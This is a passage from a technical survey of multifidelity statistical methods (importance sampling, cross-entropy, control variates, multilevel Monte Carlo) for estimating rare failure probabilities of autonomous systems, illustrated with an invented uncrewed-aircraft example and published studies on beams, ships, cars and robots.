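Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Multifidelity importance sampling*, proposed using a cheap model to build the biasing distribution. Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox (2017), in *Combining multiple surrogate models to accelerate failure probability estimation*, set out the steps, which for a simulated test are as follows:

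1. Draw $n$ scenarios from the nominal distribution and run them in the low-fidelity simulator.
2. Keep the scenarios that fail.
3. Fit a distribution $q$ to them, usually a mixture of Gaussians, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters. If nothing failed, use the nominal distribution as $q$.
4. Draw $m$ new scenarios from $q$ and run them in the high-fidelity simulator.
5. Multiply each high-fidelity failure by its weight $\pi(x)/q(x)$, add up the results and divide by $m$.

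If one low-fidelity run takes time $c_L$ and one high-fidelity run takes time $c_H$, then $n$ low-fidelity runs and $m$ high-fidelity runs take $n c_L + m c_H$ in total. Fitting the mixture adds very little to this.

The mixture suits a failure region in several pieces because each piece can have its own cluster. The clusters also spread slightly beyond the low-fidelity failures, so the tester draws some scenarios just outside that region. This helps when the same failures occur in both simulators but start under slightly different conditions. The same steps can also be used with a learned surrogate in place of the low-fidelity simulator, as in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021).

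Unlike screening, step 5 requires the tester to compute the probability of each scenario under both distributions, so each scenario has to be a list of numbers with known distributions. A tester who controls only the simulator's random seeds cannot calculate the importance weights. A Gaussian mixture suits speeds and distances better than on-off settings, such as whether the data link is working.

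### Why the estimate is unbiased

Take any fixed $q$. A scenario drawn from it always has $q(x) > 0$, so the expected contribution of one high-fidelity run is

$$\int_{q>0} I_H(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \int_{q>0} I_H(x)\,\pi(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is the total nominal probability of the failures that $q$ can draw. It equals $p$ if $q$ is positive at every scenario that can occur in use and that fails in the high-fidelity simulator. Averaging $m$ runs leaves the expected value unchanged, so the estimate is unbiased under this condition.

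The low-fidelity simulator affects only the choice of $q$, and the equation holds for every $q$ that covers the failures. Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues could therefore prove that their estimate is unbiased without assuming anything about the low-fidelity simulator's accuracy. The proof does require the tester to fix $q$ before drawing the high-fidelity scenarios.

Chaudhuri and Willcox state the stricter condition that $q$ must cover everything the nominal distribution can produce. Covering the failures is enough to estimate a failure probability, since a passing run contributes zero whatever its weight. But the stricter condition is easier to guarantee, because the tester doesn't know in advance where the failures are.

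An unbiased estimator averages to the true value over many repetitions, but a test program normally runs the procedure once. An estimator that returned zero 999 times out of 1,000 and 1,000 times the true value the other time would also be unbiased. A tester therefore also needs a small variance, which the proof does not guarantee.

### The aircraft example for the failures that both simulators report

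In the invented aircraft example, the low-fidelity simulator predicts failure in 2 of 10,000 scenarios. Of those predicted failures, 40% are real, and these real failures make up 80% of all real failures. The simplest biasing distribution is the nominal distribution restricted to the low-fidelity failure region. The tester can sample from it without fitting a mixture, by keeping only the scenarios that the low-fidelity simulator flags.

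Every flagged scenario then has the same weight, $P_L$ = 0.0002, the failure probability in the low-fidelity simulator. The estimate is $P_L$ times the share of flagged scenarios that also fail in the high-fidelity simulator. That share is 0.4, and after $m$ high-fidelity runs its relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.4}{0.4\,m}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.5}{m}}$$

Reducing the error to 10% takes 150 high-fidelity runs, or 12.5 hours on the rig at five minutes per run. Plain random sampling would need 1.25 million runs (100/0.00008), or almost 12 years of testing, to estimate the probability of the same failures equally well.

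The tester also has to find the flagged scenarios and estimate $P_L$. A million low-fidelity runs take three and a half days of computing and flag enough scenarios for the 150 high-fidelity runs, but they leave a 7% random error in $P_L$, which raises the total error from 10% to about 12%. The tester could bring the total error back to 10% with five million low-fidelity runs and 167 high-fidelity runs, which take about 18 days in all. Most of that time goes to the low-fidelity runs, which a team can usually spread over many ordinary computers.

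These figures concern only the 80% of real failures that the low-fidelity simulator detects. The restricted distribution never draws the other 20%, which breaks the condition in the proof, so the estimate settles at 0.8 in 10,000 when the true failure probability is 1 in 10,000. A Gaussian mixture is positive everywhere and so formally meets the condition, but it may draw distant failures so rarely that a few hundred runs contain none. Defensive sampling addresses this by drawing some runs from the nominal distribution.

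### Speedups and a harmful surrogate

Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues tested their method on nonlinear and time-dependent engineering models and found speedups of up to several orders of magnitude. They compared it with importance sampling that uses only the high-fidelity model, even to build the biasing distribution. That baseline is already much more efficient than plain sampling, but the comparison still favors their method in one respect, because building the baseline's distribution requires first finding many rare failures with the high-fidelity model.

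In their 2017 tests, Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox simulated a beam, fixed at one end, that vibrates after a force hits its tip. The beam's length varies at random, and a failure occurs when the displacement passes a limit, which happens in about 5 of 10,000 cases. They built each biasing distribution from 100,000 model runs, which at that failure probability produce only about 50 failures. Using a good surrogate instead of the high-fidelity model for those runs saved time and left the error about the same. The time saved becomes a smaller share of the total as the number of final high-fidelity runs grows, since every method needs those runs.

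They also built a surrogate that they expected to be accurate only for beams of length near 1, while the average length was 1.1. Its failures produced a biasing distribution with a sharp peak near 1 and very little probability elsewhere. Even with 100,000 high-fidelity runs drawn from that distribution, the relative mean-squared error stayed close to 1, which is the error of an estimator that always returns zero. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would have an error of about 0.02.

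This estimator was unbiased but useless in practice, and it was worse than ignoring the surrogate altogether. The beam has a single random input, so a narrow biasing distribution in the wrong place is enough to cause this problem, even without a complicated failure region or many conditions.

### Using several surrogates

A tester often has several candidate fast simulators and no way to rank them. For the aircraft, one might simplify the aerodynamics, another the sensors and a third the timing. Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox fit a biasing distribution to the failures of each one and draw the high-fidelity scenarios from an equal mixture:

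$$q(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j(x)$$

This limits the damage because $q$ is at least $1/k$ times each component density $q_j$. If one surrogate covers the failures well, the mixture draws them at least $1/k$ as often as that surrogate's own distribution would. Adding a correction that uses the densities $q_j$ keeps the variance to at most $k$ times that of the best single surrogate. This bound holds for ideal correction coefficients, which the tester has to approximate from the runs.

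In the beam test, the mixture of the good and bad surrogates had about the same error as the good surrogate alone, and a similar error to high-fidelity importance sampling. A second test simulated a shock wave traveling through a fluid and used three surrogates, one of them poor. The poor surrogate's biasing distribution had about the same average as the nominal distribution, so using it alone worked about as well as plain sampling. The mixture again did about as well as the better surrogates. The correction made little difference in either test.

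The mixture requires running all $k$ surrogates. This adds little computation for point-mass models, but can add much more if one of the "fast" simulators is itself a full software simulation. The mixture also cannot help find failures that every surrogate leaves out.

### Fusing separate estimates

Instead of mixing the distributions, a tester can make a separate estimate with each one and combine the results. Kramer, Marques and colleagues (2019), in *Multifidelity probability estimation via fusion of estimators*, derive the weights that minimize the variance. For $k$ independent, unbiased estimates $\hat p_j$ with variances $\sigma_j^2$, the weights and the resulting variance are

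$$\alpha_j = \frac{1/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_l 1/\sigma_l^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{\text{fused}}) = \frac{1}{\sum_l 1/\sigma_l^2}$$

For example, two estimates with errors of 10% and 20% receive weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the fused estimate has an error of about 9%. The less precise runs still improve the result slightly, whereas keeping only the best estimate would discard them.

Fusing estimates from several sampling distributions mainly protects against choosing a poor one. If a fixed number of high-fidelity runs is split equally among the distributions, the fused estimate cannot be more accurate than using every run on the best distribution, but it can be much more accurate than using them all on a poor one. In a turbulent jet simulation by Kramer and colleagues, fusion took 65% less computing time than importance sampling with the high-fidelity model alone, for a similar relative error.

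The formula can mislead because the tester has to estimate each $\sigma_j^2$ from the same runs that produced $\hat p_j$. A biasing distribution that misses most of the failures returns mostly zeros, so its estimated variance is small and it gets a large weight. If none of its runs fail, the estimated variance is zero and the formula cannot be used. A team that fuses estimates therefore has to check how many failures each one is based on.

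### Approaching very rare failures in stages

So far, finding failures with the low-fidelity simulator has relied on plain random sampling. *Multifidelity importance sampling methods for rare event simulation* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and colleagues, 2017) reports that plain random sampling works well for probabilities above about 1 in 100,000 but is insufficient near 1 in a billion. At 0.3 seconds per run, the aircraft's fast simulator would need 9.5 years to make a billion runs, which at that failure rate would produce one failure on average.

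The cross-entropy method approaches the failure region in stages. It needs a graded measure of how close each run came to failing, such as the miss distance $d(x)$. The tester starts with a loose threshold $t_1$ that perhaps 10% of random runs satisfy, and fits a distribution to those runs. New runs from that distribution come closer to failure, so the tester can tighten the threshold and fit again. At stage $s$, the parameters $v_s$ of the new distribution solve

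$$v_s = \arg\max_v \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{d(x_i)\le t_s\}\,\frac{\pi(x_i)}{q_{v_{s-1}}(x_i)}\,\log q_v(x_i)$$

This is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the runs that meet the threshold, with the usual weights to correct for the bias from the previous stage. If each stage keeps the tenth of runs closest to failure, reaching a failure probability of 1 in a billion takes about nine stages, or about 9,000 runs at 1,000 per stage.

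The multifidelity version runs most of these stages in the fastest model. Each more detailed model then starts from the distribution the previous one reached, so the high-fidelity simulator makes only the last adjustments. In a heat-transfer problem with five models of increasing detail and a failure probability of about 6 in a billion, this cut the running time almost a hundredfold compared with using the cross-entropy method on the most detailed model alone. In a flame simulation with a failure probability near 1 in a million, it cut the high-fidelity stages from about five to about one.

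A third test modeled only the wing of an uncrewed aircraft. The angle of attack, air density and Mach number varied at random, and the output was fuel burn. The surrogate interpolated between just 27 high-fidelity runs, and the method estimated a one-in-a-million value up to ten times faster. Fuel burn varies smoothly with flight conditions, which suits both interpolation and approaching the rare value in steps. By contrast, a late decision caused by a busy processor may not affect the miss distance until it happens, in which case tightening a threshold on that distance will not lead the search toward the failure.

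### Learning the surrogate and the biasing distribution together

Methods that first train a surrogate on high-fidelity runs and then estimate the failure probability with new high-fidelity runs must split a limited budget between the two steps. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (Alsup and Peherstorfer, 2020) analyzes this trade-off. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) try to use every high-fidelity run for both training and estimation.

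The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested scenario and how uncertain that prediction is. The method uses both to compute each scenario's probability of failure. It weights a large set of nominal scenarios by that probability and smooths them into a biasing distribution. It then draws a small batch of scenarios, runs them in the high-fidelity simulator, retrains the surrogate and repeats. A share of each batch comes from the nominal distribution, so the search doesn't rely entirely on an early, inaccurate surrogate. This share shrinks slowly as the runs accumulate.

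The final estimate adds a correction for the surrogate's mistakes. If $I_S(x)$ equals 1 when the surrogate predicts failure, then

$$p = \mathbb{E}_\pi[I_S(x)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[I_H(x) - I_S(x)]$$

The surrogate can evaluate the first term on a huge number of scenarios with very little computation. The correction, or residual, needs high-fidelity runs, but it is zero wherever the surrogate and the high-fidelity simulator agree. Both terms use importance weights because the scenarios come from the biasing distributions. If the aircraft's low-fidelity simulator replaces the surrogate, the first term is 2 in 10,000. The correction adds 0.2 in 10,000 for missed failures and subtracts 1.2 in 10,000 for spurious ones, which gives the true value of 1 in 10,000.

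Renganathan and Booth tested the method on two mathematical functions and two engineering formulas, repeating each test ten times. One function has four separate failure regions. The five starting points missed three of them, but the search had found all four after 45 runs. For a shaft under bending and twisting, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a million, the method came close to the right answer in fewer than 100 runs. Plain sampling would need about 21 million runs for an error of 10%. Methods that split their runs between training and estimation were inaccurate on the mathematical functions, whatever the split.

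The residual correction probably contributes less to these very large savings than it seems to. It reuses runs that trained the surrogate, and a Gaussian process of this kind passes exactly through its training data, so the correction is zero at those runs even if the surrogate is badly wrong elsewhere. Only runs that the surrogate has not yet been trained on can expose an error. The argument that the estimate is unbiased wrongly assumes that the surrogate is independent of the runs used to check it. The good results are better evidence that a Gaussian process can learn a smooth function of two to five inputs from a few hundred runs than that the correction works. To guarantee an unbiased estimate, a tester could stop updating the surrogate and the biasing distribution at some point, then compute the correction from fresh high-fidelity runs only.

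The guarantee that the search will eventually visit every failure region also assumes an unlimited number of runs. Renganathan and Booth note other limits. Gaussian processes and the smoothing step both become less practical as the number of inputs grows, abrupt changes in the simulator's response may slow the method down, and the method does not handle discrete settings directly. The first and last of these limits matter for autonomy software because it has many inputs and makes discrete choices.

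### Scenarios with many inputs

Large numbers of inputs make all of these methods harder to use. A one-minute encounter with a new gust value ten times per second has 600 gust inputs, before the tester adds traffic or sensor noise. Even a single Gaussian over 100 inputs has 5,150 parameters, so 200 low-fidelity failures are far too few to fit one without strong simplifying assumptions.

*Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Cheng and Doostan, 2025) avoids this problem by not fitting a distribution to the failures. Its algorithm instead generates samples using the derivatives of the low-fidelity model, which indicate how the model's output changes when each input changes slightly. This reduced the estimation error most clearly for problems with many inputs and few high-fidelity runs. The high-fidelity simulator can remain a black box, but the low-fidelity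 one has to supply derivatives. That is feasible for a simple motion model, but awkward for one full of if-then rules.

Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, train a neural network that compresses the inputs into a short description before predicting the result. As the biasing distribution moves toward the failures, they run the high-fidelity model only on scenarios that lie near the predicted boundary between failure and success and whose compressed descriptions differ from those of scenarios already tested. On problems with up to 100 inputs, their method achieved accuracy comparable to adaptive importance sampling with the high-fidelity model, using substantially fewer high-fidelity runs. The test problems were benchmark functions and physical equations, which may be easier to handle than a system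 that has as many inputs and switches between modes.

### A naval example with two ship-motion codes

*Low-Fidelity Samples for High-Fidelity Density Estimation* applies a related idea to ship motions in waves. It uses two simulation codes, the detailed LAMP and the simpler SC, and takes the largest heave (vertical movement) and the largest roll (side-to-side tilt) from each simulated record. It aims to estimate the whole probability distribution of each maximum in LAMP, especially the extremes.

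The same random seed identifies a record in both codes, so the engineer can compute the LAMP counterpart of any SC maximum. One of the study's comparisons covers the LAMP results for 40 of 2,000 SC records, the 20 with the largest SC maxima and the 20 with the smallest. The engineer uses the SC maxima to choose which records to run in the slower LAMP code, then bases the estimate on the LAMP values.

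Choosing records by their SC maximum also avoids the problem of many inputs. A record's selection probability and weight both depend on that one number, so the engineer doesn't need a distribution over every wave in the record. A tester could do the same with the aircraft by selecting encounters by their miss distance in the fast simulator, as long as both simulators can reproduce the same encounter.

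The study does not test autonomy. Both codes calculate how a hull responds to the sea, and neither includes software that decides where to steer or whether to break off.

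## Using the fast simulator as a control variate

A control variate is a quantity that is quick to compute and shows whether a small sample of slow runs was unusually lucky or unlucky. A tester can use the fast simulator this way by running the same scenarios in both simulators and many more in the fast one alone. The tester then corrects the slow simulator's average using the difference between the fast simulator's averages on the shared scenarios and on the larger set. All the scenarios come from the nominal distribution, unlike in importance sampling. For a smooth measure, such as the average distance at which two aircraft pass, the method can save most of the computing time. It saves much less for rare failures, because the savings then depend on the same scenarios failing in both simulators.

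### Correcting an average

Suppose a tester wants the average miss distance of the uncrewed aircraft (the numbers are again invented). Over 200 encounters, the slow simulator averages 620 meters and the fast one 600 meters. Over 20,000 encounters, the fast simulator averages 630 meters. The first 200 encounters were evidently closer than usual, so the slow simulator's average is probably too low. If its miss distance typically changes by 0.9 meters for each meter of change in the fast one, the corrected average is 620 + 0.9 × (630 − 600), or 647 meters.

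In general, let $H(x)$ and $L(x)$ be the results of scenario $x$ in the high- and low-fidelity simulators. The tester draws $m$ scenarios from the nominal distribution, runs all of them in the fast simulator, and runs the first $n$ in the slow one as well. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar H_n + \alpha\left(\bar L_m - \bar L_n\right)$$

where the bars are averages over the first $n$ or all $m$ scenarios, and $\alpha$ is a coefficient that sets the size of the correction.

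The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\alpha$. Both fast averages measure the same quantity over scenarios from the same distribution, so their difference is zero on average. If the fast simulator makes every miss distance 100 meters too long, both averages rise by 100 meters and the error cancels. To reduce variance, the fast simulator's results only have to rise and fall with the slow simulator's from scenario to scenario.

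How well it does so determines the random error. Let $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_L$ be the standard deviations of the two results and $r$ their correlation. Peherstorfer and colleagues give the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{m}\right)\left(\alpha^2\sigma_L^2 - 2\alpha r\,\sigma_H\sigma_L\right)$$

The first term is the variance of plain sampling. The second is smallest at

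$$\alpha^* = r\,\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_L}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{n}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{n}{m}\right)r^2\right]$$

With a very large number of fast runs, the variance falls to $1-r^2$ times that of plain sampling, and further fast runs cannot reduce it.

### Dividing the budget between the simulators

Multifidelity Monte Carlo is the version of this method that chooses $n$ and $m$ to minimize the variance for a fixed budget. Let $w$ now stand for the cost ratio. The best number of fast runs per slow run is

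$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{w\,(1-r^2)}}$$

so the tester makes more fast runs when they are cheaper or track the slow simulator more closely. At this allocation, the squared error relative to plain sampling at the same total cost is

$$\left[\sqrt{1-r^2}+\sqrt{w\,r^2}\right]^2$$

The first square root reflects the variation that the fast simulator cannot predict, and the second reflects the computing time it uses. The inverse of the whole expression is the gain, the factor by which the method reduces the computing time needed to reach a given error.

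If the miss distances in the two simulators have a correlation of 0.95 and a fast run takes 1/1,000 of the computing time of a slow run, the tester should make about 96 fast runs per slow run. This reduces the squared error by a factor of about 8.5 compared with plain sampling. The factor drops quickly with the correlation, to about 1.8 at a correlation of 0.7. Speeding up the fast simulator would not help much in either case. Even if its runs took no time, the factors would be only about 10 and 2.

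### Why rare failures are hard

To estimate a failure probability, the tester replaces each miss distance with a verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that the relevant correlation is then between the two models' verdicts, and that it depends on how consistently the models classify the same scenario.

Let $a$ be the number of scenarios that fail in both simulators, $b$ the number of spurious failures, $c$ the number of missed failures and $d$ the number of scenarios that pass in both. The correlation between the verdicts is

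$$r = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}$$

When failures are rare, $d$ is far larger than the other three. Dividing the top and bottom by $d$ and letting $d$ grow leaves

$$r \approx \frac{a}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)}} = \sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

*The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (Crall, 2023) proves this limit and includes a proof checked by the software Lean.

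In the aircraft example, precision is 40% and recall is 80%, so the correlation is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.8}$, or 0.57. The gain is only a factor of about 1.4. Estimating the failure probability to within 10% would take about 695,000 slow runs and 15 million fast ones. On a single rig, the total time falls from 9.5 years to about 6.7.

Under the formula, 68% of the original variance remains even if the fast runs take no compute time. Of this, 48 percentage points remain because only some of the scenarios the fast simulator flags are real failures. The other 20 points come from the failures it misses. Reducing the variance tenfold would require precision and recall of about 95% each, even if the fast runs took no compute time.

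Spurious failures reduce the benefit of the control variate much more than that of screening. If precision were 4% and recall were unchanged, screening would still find failures quickly, but the gain from the control variate would shrink to about 2%.

For rare failures, the best value of the coefficient $\alpha$ is roughly the fast simulator's precision, here 0.4, because each extra flagged scenario in the sample brings 0.4 extra real failures on average. Any value above 0.8 gives a higher variance than ignoring the fast simulator. With $\alpha = 1$, which seems the natural choice, the variance is about 40% higher than for plain sampling, because the simulators disagree on 140 scenarios per million and only 100 per million are real failures.

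Chakroborty, Dhulipala and Shields (2024), in *Covariance-Free Bi-Fidelity Control Variates Importance Sampling for Rare Event Reliability Analysis*, show how misleading the correlation between raw outputs can be. In one test, they used a mathematical function with a failure probability of about 4 in 1,000 as the slow model, and made fast models by adding either a constant or random noise to it. In another, they simulated fluid in a square cavity and counted a run as a failure if the flow at the center was too fast. They made the fast models for this test by leaving a nonlinear term out of the equations and multiplying the output by different factors. The last column of the table applies the formula above, assuming the fast runs take no computing time.

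| Fast model | Correlation of outputs | Correlation of verdicts | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function, shifted so that it fails twice as often | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Function, shifted so that it fails a quarter as often | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.3 |
| Function with added noise | 0.91 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Fluid flow, output unchanged | 0.89 | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| Fluid flow, output multiplied by 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

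A constant shift does not change the correlation of the outputs, but it moves the point at which the model predicts a failure. In the flow problem, the outputs had a correlation of 0.89 overall but only 0.26 among the real failures, because the missing term matters most at high speeds. A fast flight model that is accurate in gentle maneuvers could have the same weakness in violent ones.

Small samples also cause problems. Testers usually estimate the correlation and the coefficient $\alpha$ from a pilot run, a small first batch of scenarios run in both simulators. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a pilot run of 500 scenarios has a 95% chance of producing no failures in the slow simulator, and then it gives no usable correlation. The final estimate can even be negative. Suppose 10,000 scenarios produce no failures in the slow simulator, and the fast simulator flags three of them when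 it would flag two on average. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the estimated failure probability is 0.4 × (0.0002 − 0.0003), or −4 in 100,000.

### Savings measured on cars and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to driving and to a walking robot. Its estimator is nearly the same as the one above, except that the extra $k$ fast runs do not include the paired ones. The best coefficient is then multiplied by $k/(k+n)$. The paper notes that estimating the coefficient from the same runs as the average adds a very small bias, which a tester can avoid by using separate data.

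Their largest saving came in an experiment with real driving data. They rebuilt 138 recorded events at intersections in a simulator that reconstructs what the car's cameras saw, and ran another 781 simulated events without a real counterpart. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.995, and the control variate cut the variance by 83%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision. Almost all the remaining error came from the limited number of simulated events, so more simulation would have reduced it further.

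A second experiment also used two simulators, as in the aircraft example. Other road users follow fixed paths in the fast simulator and react to the car in the slow one. The experiment measured how far the car's path departed from a reference path in scenes near a long vehicle. The two simulators' results had a correlation of 0.79, and the estimate from 350 paired runs was as precise as one from 715 runs of the slow simulator alone.

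The same experiment also measured how often the car came within one second of a collision, which is much closer to a pass-or-fail result. The correlation for this measure was only about 0.43 at intersections. With the 565 paired and 1,320 extra runs that Luo and colleagues used there, the variance formula gives a reduction of about 13%.

They tried to raise low correlations by training a small neural network to predict the slow simulator's result from all the fast simulator's measurements and some features of the scene, then using that prediction as the control variate instead of the raw fast result. For intersections, the largest variance reduction across the two plotted measures rose from 22% to 35%. In the scenes near a long vehicle, the correlation rose to 0.83 and the number of paired runs fell to 303. Pairs used to train the network can't also count toward the estimate, but training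 on other kinds of scenes still helped and left all the pairs for the estimate. For the aircraft, such a network could use the fast simulator's miss distance and closing speed as well as its pass-or-fail result, but it would still need examples of failures in the slow simulator to learn from.

Luo and colleagues measured how closely the walking robot followed speed commands in 200 two-second trials. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, so the raw simulation was almost useless as a control variate. A network trained on 50 of the real and simulated pairs raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance of the estimate still fell by only about 6%, partly because 150 pairs remained for computing it.

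These savings apply to averages, and Luo and colleagues state that rare, severe outcomes need separate treatment. They also assume that all test scenarios come from the distribution of interest, whereas real data often contain a disproportionate number of interesting cases. That assumption is particularly doubtful for military flight trials, because testers choose the encounters in advance. A program could replay its recorded flights in a simulator and form pairs in the same way, but the result would describe the average planned trial unless the testers also weighted the flights to match expected use.

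### Sharing the scenario and its disturbances

A pair of runs is useful only if both simulators receive the same scenario, including every random disturbance. Suppose 1% of starting positions are dangerous, and the aircraft fails only from those, in 1% of gust patterns, for an overall failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the fast simulator is perfect except that it draws its own gusts. When the aircraft fails in the slow simulator, it then fails in the fast one only 1% of the time. Precision and recall are both 1%, the correlation is about 0.01, and the method gains almost nothing. As when replaying candidate failures, both simulators must use the same recorded gusts and noise, because sharing a random seed is not enough.

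A hardware-in-the-loop rig adds randomness. The tester can control the simulated wind and traffic, but the flight computer may finish a calculation at slightly different times from run to run, and a real sensor produces its own noise. If these differences determine whether the aircraft fails, they limit the correlation between the two simulators' results, however good the fast simulator is.

The tester can record the hardware's noise and feed it to the fast simulator only for the paired runs. The much larger set of extra fast runs has no matching hardware runs, so it needs artificial noise. If the artificial noise differs from the real noise, the two fast averages no longer have the same expected value, and the correction becomes biased. Using artificial noise in all the fast runs avoids this bias but lowers the correlation.

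*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) handles a similar problem with real robot arms. The researchers sampled a set of real setups and recreated all of them in simulation, matching the objects, their starting positions and the lighting. They then chose some at random for real trials. Because they recreated every setup in the same way, the simulations paired with real trials remained comparable to the extra simulations without them.

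One study used a correction with $\alpha = 1$ and a method that gives valid confidence intervals for small samples. It needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials to reach similar bounds on the robot's average performance than with real trials alone. In one case, simulation differed too much from reality to help. The reduction in trials is modest and applies to average performance on everyday handling tasks. It would probably be smaller in a test of rare failures on a flight-control rig.

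Simulations can also be matched one step at a time. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) resets a simulator to a state recorded on the real robot, repeats the robot's action and compares what happens next. This prevents the small differences that build up when two simulators start together and run separately. But the comparison covers only single steps, so a tester still has to work out from them whether a whole flight would end in failure.

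### Using more than two simulators

Multilevel Monte Carlo applies the same idea to a chain of models. With a slow simulator $H$, a medium one $L_1$ and a fast one $L_2$, it uses the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \mathbb{E}[L_2] + \mathbb{E}[L_1-L_2] + \mathbb{E}[H-L_1]$$

and estimates each term from its own runs. The fast simulator handles the first term, which needs the most runs. If neighboring models nearly agree, the differences vary little, and a few expensive runs are enough for the last term.

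Multilevel Monte Carlo suits models that differ in one adjustable setting, such as the time step, because the tester can predict how quickly the differences shrink as the step gets shorter. A point-mass model, a full software simulation and a hardware rig differ in too many ways for the tester to make that prediction. The method also corrects with a coefficient of 1, which would increase the variance in the aircraft example.

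The classical control variate method requires the exact average of the fast simulator's output. Nobody knows that average for a complicated simulator, so testers using approximate control variates, a more general family, estimate it from extra runs. *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) covers many ways of doing this with several models and looks for the allocation of runs that minimizes the variance within a total budget. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) describes the multilevel, multifidelity and approximate versions all as corrections to an average from the slow model.

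An additional fast simulator helps only if it provides information that the others do not. Peherstorfer and colleagues show that how much one model improves the estimate depends on all the other models used. A second point-mass model that omits the same effects as the first would add little, while a model of processor timing might help even if it predicted few failures on its own.

### Combining control variates with importance sampling

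Importance sampling addresses the main weakness of control variates, which is that the sample contains too few failures. The tester draws scenarios from a biasing distribution $q$ as before, but runs each one in both simulators. The fast simulator's weighted verdicts then serve as the control variate for the slow simulator's weighted verdicts.

Chakroborty and colleagues propose a version that does not require the tester to estimate the correlation:

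1. Estimate the fast simulator's failure probability, $P_L$, with a staged search that moves toward failure step by step.
2. Build $q$ by multiplying the nominal distribution by a smooth function of the fast simulator's safety margin. The function is close to 1 for clear failures and close to 0 for clear passes.
3. Draw scenarios from $q$ and run each one in both simulators.
4. Add up the weights of the slow failures and divide by the sum of the weights of the fast failures.
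5. Multiply $P_L$ by this ratio.

In symbols, with $I_H$ and $I_L$ equal to 1 for a failure in the slow and fast simulators,

$$\hat p = \hat P_L\,\frac{\sum_i I_H(x_i)\,\pi(x_i)/q(x_i)}{\sum_i I_L(x_i)\,\pi(x_i)/q(x_i)}$$

This is a control-variate estimate with $\alpha$ set to the ratio, which makes the other terms cancel. For the aircraft, the ratio should approach one half, which turns the fast simulator's 2 in 10,000 into the correct 1 in 10,000. The coefficient of 0.5 is close to 0.4, the best value for plain sampling. Chakroborty and colleagues prove that a coefficient chosen this way reduces the variance of plain sampling if failures are rare, there are enough fast runs, and at least half of the real failures also appear in the fast simulator.

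As a check, they estimate that share from the same runs. But if the fast simulator shows a wide safety margin for some group of real failures, samples from $q$ will rarely include them, and the estimated share will look better than the true share. The method therefore requires the fast simulator to show a failure or near-failure wherever the slow simulator shows a failure.

The published tests do not show a large saving. One test simulated a five-story building shaking under a varying load, with a fast model that included only one or two of the building's five modes of vibration. The failure probability was about 4.3 in 1,000. Over 100 repetitions with 40,000 slow runs each, the control variate method had a relative error of 12.7%, compared with 13.8% for multifidelity importance sampling and 13.5% for an earlier combined method. By the formula for plain sampling, 40,000 slow runs would give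 an error of about 8%. One likely reason is that the method draws scenarios in chains, where each scenario depends on the one before, so they carry less information than independent draws. Importance sampling should compare better with plain sampling when failures are much rarer, but this test shows only that the three methods perform similarly.

The aircraft example suggests that importance sampling saves most of the slow runs and the control variate saves only a few more. Suppose all the failures that the fast simulator misses are among its near misses, which make up another 8 in 10,000 scenarios. A tester who draws half the runs from the flagged scenarios and half from the near misses needs about 540 slow runs for a 10% error, down from a million without importance sampling. Adding the fast simulator's verdict as a control variate, with the best coefficient, lowers this to about 500. If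 the tester drew only flagged scenarios, the control variate would add nothing, because the fast simulator's verdict would be the same in every run. Chakroborty and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general, and recommend control variates as a supplement that removes some of the error left by an imperfect biasing distribution.

That leftover error can be large. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) estimated how often an automated car hits a car that overtakes it and cuts in front. They built several biasing distributions from three simplified driver models, none of which had to match the tested car. They formed control variates from the densities of those distributions, as Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox did in the correction to their mixture. The averages of these control variates are known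 exactly, so the method needs no extra runs.

Each scenario had more than 1,400 variables, and using a control variate for every combination of distributions over time would be infeasible. Even ten distributions and 100 time steps give about $10^{102}$ combinations. Yang and colleagues therefore used only the few moments when the driver models predicted a risk of collision. They grouped the runs by the number of such moments and fitted separate coefficients for each group.

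The correction made the evaluation about ten times more efficient than importance sampling alone. The setup somewhat favored the correction, because the tested car and one of the three driver models used the same standard driving formula. Even so, the result shows that control variates can greatly improve efficiency after importance sampling has produced the failures, especially if the biasing distributions fit the tested system poorly.

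## Choosing the simulator for each run as the search proceeds

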